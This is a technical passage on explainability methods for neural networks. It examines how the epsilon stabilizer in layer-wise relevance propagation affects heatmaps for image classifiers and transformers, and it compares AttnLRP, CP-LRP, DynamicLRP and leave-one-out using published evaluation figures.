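The first and third rows differ in the convolutional layers, where the alpha-beta rule works better than LRP-0 by this measure. The second and third rows differ only in the rule for the dense layers, since both use the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 in the layers below. The fourth and fifth rows differ in the same way, but with α = 2.

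On VOC, switching only the dense layers to the epsilon rule raised the share of relevance inside the box from 40.3% to 53.9% for α = 1, and from 45.2% to 50.4% for α = 2. On ImageNet, the share fell slightly in both cases, although μ_w rose. The rise in μ_w came from small objects. Where the box covered at most a quarter of the image, the share rose from 30.6% to 34.7% for α = 1, so it must have fallen for some larger objects.

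We would expect this result if the dense layers mainly separate classes. On a VOC photograph with a cat and a dog, a positive-only map for "cat" also highlights the dog, which lies outside the cat's box. A rule that keeps negative contributions can give the dog negative relevance, which is left out of the measure because only positive relevance is included. Most ImageNet pictures have no labelled object from a competing class, so a map that highlights every object scores only slightly worse.

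Using LRP-0 in every layer worked better than the positive-only rule on VOC but worse on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the poor ImageNet result to the depth of VGG-16, which has 21 layers by their count, compared with 13 in CaffeNet. They argue that gradients can become noisier in a deeper network. However, both the network and the images differed between the two tests, so the number of objects in a picture could also explain the difference.

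The test also doesn't show how the size of ε affects the results, because the composite used a tiny ε and the experiment did not vary it. The test supports using a rule close to LRP-0 rather than the alpha-beta rule in the dense layers, but it doesn't show that the stabilizer contributed anything. It also did not include Montavon's large ε in the upper convolutional layers.

### Boxes and faithfulness

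A faithful map marks what the network used, which may lie outside the object's bounding box. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water, but this would lower its μ score. A program that found objects without using the network and coloured them red would get a perfect score.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked whether their networks relied on the objects. They replaced either the inside of the box around the object or everything outside it with average colours, and measured the change in the correct class's score. When equal areas were covered, hiding the object lowered the score more than hiding the background on both datasets, and the difference was especially clear for small objects. They acknowledge that both datasets have some bias from context, and that they have to assume for the test that the networks decide mainly by the object.

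Their answer makes the measure reasonable for large differences. On VOC, the positive-only maps placed 60% of their positive relevance outside the box, which is hard to reconcile with a network that depends mostly on the object. But the measure doesn't establish the right share. If the object supplied 70% of the evidence in a picture, a map with 70% of its relevance in the box would be more faithful than one with 95%. Differences of a percentage point, like those in μ on ImageNet, are therefore almost no evidence about faithfulness.

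Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU in the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues found that its map stays identical when they randomize the last layer of VGG-16, so it can't explain which class the network chose. On ImageNet, it still put 71.0% of its positive relevance inside the boxes, more than any other method in the table, compared with 63.2% for LRP-0.

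### Where the composite does worse

On a network that answers the CLEVR questions about images, however, Samek and colleagues report that using the positive-only rule in every layer outperformed a composite of the alpha-beta and epsilon rules on the image side. The network has four convolutional layers and at least seven dense ones, so it is much less safe to assume that dense layers add little noise. Sixt and Landgraf also argued that a positive-only map of such a network can find the right object without reflecting the final layers, so the comparison may measure how well the maps find objects more than how faithful they are to the network.

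For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, partly because it has no parameter to tune, though they describe it as too unselective for typical image classifiers. Where an objective measure of quality exists, they recommend trying different combinations of rules and parameters. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) lists the number of possible settings as one difficulty of using rule-based methods on modern architectures. The choice of measure also matters, since ranking methods by the bounding boxes on ImageNet would put guided backpropagation ahead of LRP-0.

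## What role does epsilon play in transformers?

The epsilon rule distributes relevance among the terms of a weighted sum. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes many weighted sums, but it also multiplies activations together and rescales whole activation vectors, and those steps need other rules.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Each block of the transformer updates these vectors in two stages. In the attention stage, linear layers compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The output for a token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. In the second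 stage, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. A residual addition adds each stage's output to its input, and normalisation layers keep the vectors at a steady size.

| Part | Does the epsilon rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Linear layers | Yes, directly |
| Residual additions | Yes, as a sum of two contributions |
| Activation functions | No, relevance passes through unchanged |
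| Normalisation | Only if the divisor counts as a constant |
| Attention weights times values | To the sum, but each product needs a rule of its own |
| Softmax | No |

Normalisation shows why some steps need special treatment. One common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square. Doubling the whole input vector leaves the output unchanged, so gradient times input adds up to almost zero across the vector. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, note that a linear approximation at the actual input would lose about 99% of the relevance at such a layer. They follow a proposal by Ali and colleagues from 2022, which treats the divisor as a constant. Each output then sends its relevance back to the input it came from. (Normalisation layers contain a small constant of their own, also written ε. It belongs to the forward pass and has nothing to do with the stabilizer.)

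### Softmax and exploding relevance

In a plain ReLU network, small denominators are harmless under LRP-0 because a neuron's relevance contains its activation as a factor. The same is true in a transformer if every step assigns zero relevance to a value of zero. Softmax makes this difficult because, when all N logits are zero, each attention weight is still 1/N and can have nonzero relevance.

Some earlier versions of LRP passed the relevance of an attention weight straight to its logit. Suppose a logit is the sum of contributions +2 and −2 and receives a relevance of 0.1. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the epsilon rule then divides by 10⁻⁶ and sends messages of +200,000 and −200,000. When Achtibat and colleagues explained a language model's answer to a question about Mount Everest, two earlier softmax rules caused this problem, producing relevances as large as 10¹⁵ and heatmaps that looked like random noise.

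AttnLRP uses a different rule. If x_i is a logit, s_i is its attention weight and R(s_i) is the relevance of that weight, the logit receives:

R(x_i) = x_i · (R(s_i) − s_i · Σ_k R(s_k))

This rule has no denominator, and its factor x_i ensures that a logit of zero receives no relevance. In the Everest example, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4. A larger ε could also have limited the explosion, but it would only have hidden a fault in the softmax rule. For example, ε = 1 would reduce the messages of 200,000 to 0.2.

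The rule for attention weights times values does contain a stabilizer. AttnLRP first divides the output's relevance among the products in the sum, as the epsilon rule would, and then gives half of each product's share to the attention weight and half to the value:

message = weight · value / (2 · output + ε) · relevance of the output

The 2 is needed because applying the ordinary epsilon rule to both factors would distribute the relevance twice. It also halves the effect of ε, so an output equal to ε keeps two thirds of its relevance instead of half.

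Achtibat and colleagues say they omit the sign of the output from the printed formula for brevity. Code must include it, because many values inside a transformer are negative and still hold relevance.

### Different rules for text and images

AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule in the linear layers of language models. In vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat them much like tokens, it uses the gamma rule in the linear and convolutional layers. Achtibat and colleagues chose different rules because the maps for vision transformers were very noisy, while those for language models were sparse and had no visible noise. They hypothesize that this difference arises because text is discrete.

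Since transformers have negative pre-activations, AttnLRP's version of the gamma rule strengthens the contributions that have the same sign as the pre-activation. For a neuron with contributions of +3 and −2.99 and a relevance of 1, setting γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution to 6, so the denominator becomes 3.01 and the messages are about 1.99 and −0.99. Under the epsilon rule with ε = 0.1, the messages are about 27.3 and −27.2. Unlike the epsilon rule, the gamma rule changes the proportions between contributions and conserves the neuron's relevance.

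Achtibat and colleagues tested the maps by removing parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. The score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better and a random order scores about zero. They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, a method from Ali and colleagues that treats attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values.

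| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

For the vision transformer, the choice of rule in the linear layers affected the score far more than the treatment of attention. Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in CP-LRP raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06. Switching from this version of CP-LRP to AttnLRP, which also uses the gamma rule but handles attention differently, added only 0.13.

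This comparison favours the gamma rule over an epsilon rule with almost no damping. CP-LRP originally set ε to zero, and AttnLRP requires ε to be much smaller than the value it stabilizes, so that it absorbs negligible relevance. Achtibat and colleagues say users must tune the gamma rule's parameter to the model and dataset. A larger ε, tuned with the same care, might have narrowed the gap.

Both LRP methods use the epsilon rule in the linear layers of the language models, so AttnLRP's lead comes from how it handles attention and other products. The lead depends on the architecture. On Mixtral 8x7B, which routes tokens through specialised subnetworks, the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer to questions about a text in 96% of cases for AttnLRP and 50% for CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, which has standard attention layers, the figures were 94% and 91%.

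### Running the rule without division

An implementation can omit ε if it is not meant to absorb any relevance. In their 2025 paper on transformers, Arras and colleagues compute LRP as gradient times input with a modified backward pass. The linear layers need no changes because LRP-0 and gradient times input already give the same result there. For the other steps, they rewrite the calculation so that automatic differentiation treats part of it as a constant, while the output stays the same.

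For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the output is 2. The derivative is 4 with respect to the weight and 0.5 with respect to the value, so gradient times input assigns 2 to each factor, or 4 in total. For AttnLRP's equal split, the code writes the product as the sum of two halves and treats one half as a constant, so each factor gets 1. For CP-LRP's rule, the code treats the attention weight as a constant, so the value gets the whole 2.

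For an activation function, the code multiplies the input by the ratio of output to input and holds that ratio constant. Many transformers use GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so the ratio is that probability. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases. At pre-activations of −0.02 and 0.02, the ratio is 0.49 and 0.51 for GELU, but 0 and 1 for ReLU. One argument for damping weak neurons was that they switch on and off abruptly, which mostly does not apply to GELU.

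The modified backward pass does not divide by a pre-activation in the linear layers, so it needs no stabilizer there and avoids the noise or damping that an explicit ε may cause. It is also faster than LXT, the toolbox published with AttnLRP, because LXT computes relevance explicitly in each layer. For AttnLRP, the median speed-up over LXT was 1.83 to 1.98 times on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the graphics card.

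To compare methods, Arras and colleagues used more than 28,000 sentences from Wikipedia in which a language model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. At least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, so the model can't simply match the verb to the nearest noun. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the two forms, using only sentences the model got right. The table shows how often one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject.

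| Model | LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69% | 78% | – | 78% | 29% | 8% |
| BERT-large | 56% | 64% | – | 56% | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | 74% | 71% | 87% | 59% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 78% | 89% | 58% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69% | 88% | 69% | 28% | 37% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 89% | 61% | 28% | 38% | 24% |

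The method in the LRP column treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. ALTI-Logit also splits the score into contributions, but it doesn't trace them back through the feed-forward networks. No method performs best in every case, and Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the ranking changes between model families.

On GPT-2 small, LRP finds the subject in 74% of sentences, while ordinary gradient times input does no better than chance. Both methods use the same derivatives in the linear layers, without the stabilizer ε. LRP's improvement must therefore come from its modified non-linear steps, so good explanations of a language model do not require filtering by ε.

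The highest share of positive relevance on the subject was only 41%, for LRP on GPT-2 XL. As with the bounding boxes for images, some of the rest may fall on evidence the model used, such as an article or an earlier verb.

Removing the division removes the filter along with the numerical problem. A user who wants damping has to add it back, which the same technique allows. One would multiply each pre-activation's gradient by its retention factor while leaving the forward value unchanged:

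new z_j = r_j · z_j + (1 − r_j) · z_j

Here r_j = |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε), and the code treats r_j and the second term as constants. The derivative becomes r_j times its former value, so gradient times input gives exactly the messages of the epsilon rule. This version contains a fraction again, but its value stays between 0 and 1. Damping is now a deliberate choice rather than a side effect of preventing division by zero.

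### One set of rules for any architecture

LXT needs an adapted copy of each model it supports. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this by defining rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication instead of whole layers. Their method, DynamicLRP, follows the computation graph, the record of operations that a library such as PyTorch keeps in order to calculate gradients. They wrote rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including speech recognition and state-space models. (Coverage only means that a rule exists for the operation, not that the rule is a good one.)

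PyTorch's computation graph often lacks values that LRP needs. For example, an addition c = a + b has a derivative of 1 with respect to both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't store a and b, but LRP uses both to divide up c's relevance. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation that stored enough to reconstruct the missing values. It then computes the postponed relevance and propagates it along the same path.

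For linear layers and attention, Lee and Millan Arias give rules with a small ε in the denominator. For addition, they describe a rule that needs almost no protection against small denominators:

R_a = R_c · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

The denominator is zero only if both inputs are zero. But like LRP-abs, this rule loses the inputs' signs. If a residual addition combines +5 and −4 and the result has a relevance of 1, the inputs get 0.56 and 0.44, even though the −4 reduced the result. The modified backward pass would keep the opposite signs here without division.

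DynamicLRP aims to conserve relevance at each operation instead of each layer, although a stabilizer breaks this slightly at every division. The paper's main results measure coverage and faithfulness, not the relevance lost to the stabilizer. On VGG, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on a removal test similar to the one for AttnLRP, compared with 1.69 for a specialised implementation. When it explained answers to questions about a text, the most relevant token was correct in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large.

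### Disagreement with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time and records the change in the output, as Occlusion-1 does for pixels. It needs a separate run of the model for every feature, so a faster method that gave similar values would be useful. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes two reasons why LRP often gives different values, neither of which is the size of ε.

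The first is the rule for products. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs with values of 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. If it multiplies the first two and then the third, equal splitting gives the third input 12 and the others 6 each. If it multiplies the last two first, the first input gets 12 instead. The function is the same, and setting any input to zero changes the output by 24 either way. You et al. describe this as a failure of the epsilon rule for products, but it happens even at ε = 0, because equal splitting involves no division for ε to stabilize. They also built two small attention networks for handwritten digits that differed only in the order of multiplication, and LRP produced different relevances for the two.

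The second proposed cause is the softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the actual logits. Suppose two tokens both have logits of 10, so each has an attention weight of 0.5. The slope of the first weight with respect to its own logit is 0.25, so a linear approximation predicts that setting this logit to zero would lower the weight by 2.5. The weight can't fall that far, and actually drops to about 0.00005. The approximation fails because the change in the logit is too large, and a stabilizer could not fix that.

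You et al. tested this explanation on BERT with two movie review datasets. CP-LRP, which sends no relevance through the softmax, agreed with leave-one-out more closely than AttnLRP did. Treating the attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. But AttnLRP does better in tests that remove or insert many tokens in order of relevance. Which method looks more faithful therefore depends on whether the test removes tokens one at a time or in groups.

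A large enough ε could still add to the disagreement. In the earlier example network with biases, LRP-0 matched the effect of removing each input, and a larger ε moved the map away from those effects. The tiny constants usually used in transformers don't do this unless a denominator is also tiny.

### Relevance inside language models

Recent work mostly keeps this minimal role for ε. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes the relevance of individual tokens in models that process both text and images. It adopts AttnLRP's rules and describes the epsilon rule as a way to stabilize propagation when a denominator is near zero.

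Other researchers use relevance to study a model's internal parts. Achtibat and colleagues gave the small language model Phi-1.5 a prompt about where ice bears live and traced its answer, "Arctic", to a neuron in layer 17 that responds to cold places. When they switched that neuron off and amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. RelP, a method presented by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues in 2025, uses relevance for circuit discovery, the search for groups of components that together produce a behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent and specific such circuits are, cites RelP.

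Damping can distort comparisons between layers. If the stabilizer absorbs 5% of the relevance in each of 32 blocks, only 19% reaches the bottom of the model. Rescaling hides this loss in a heatmap of the input, but in a ranking of components from different layers, the early layers would look less important because their relevance had passed through more denominators. Anyone who compares layers this way should set ε to zero or measure how much relevance each layer absorbs.
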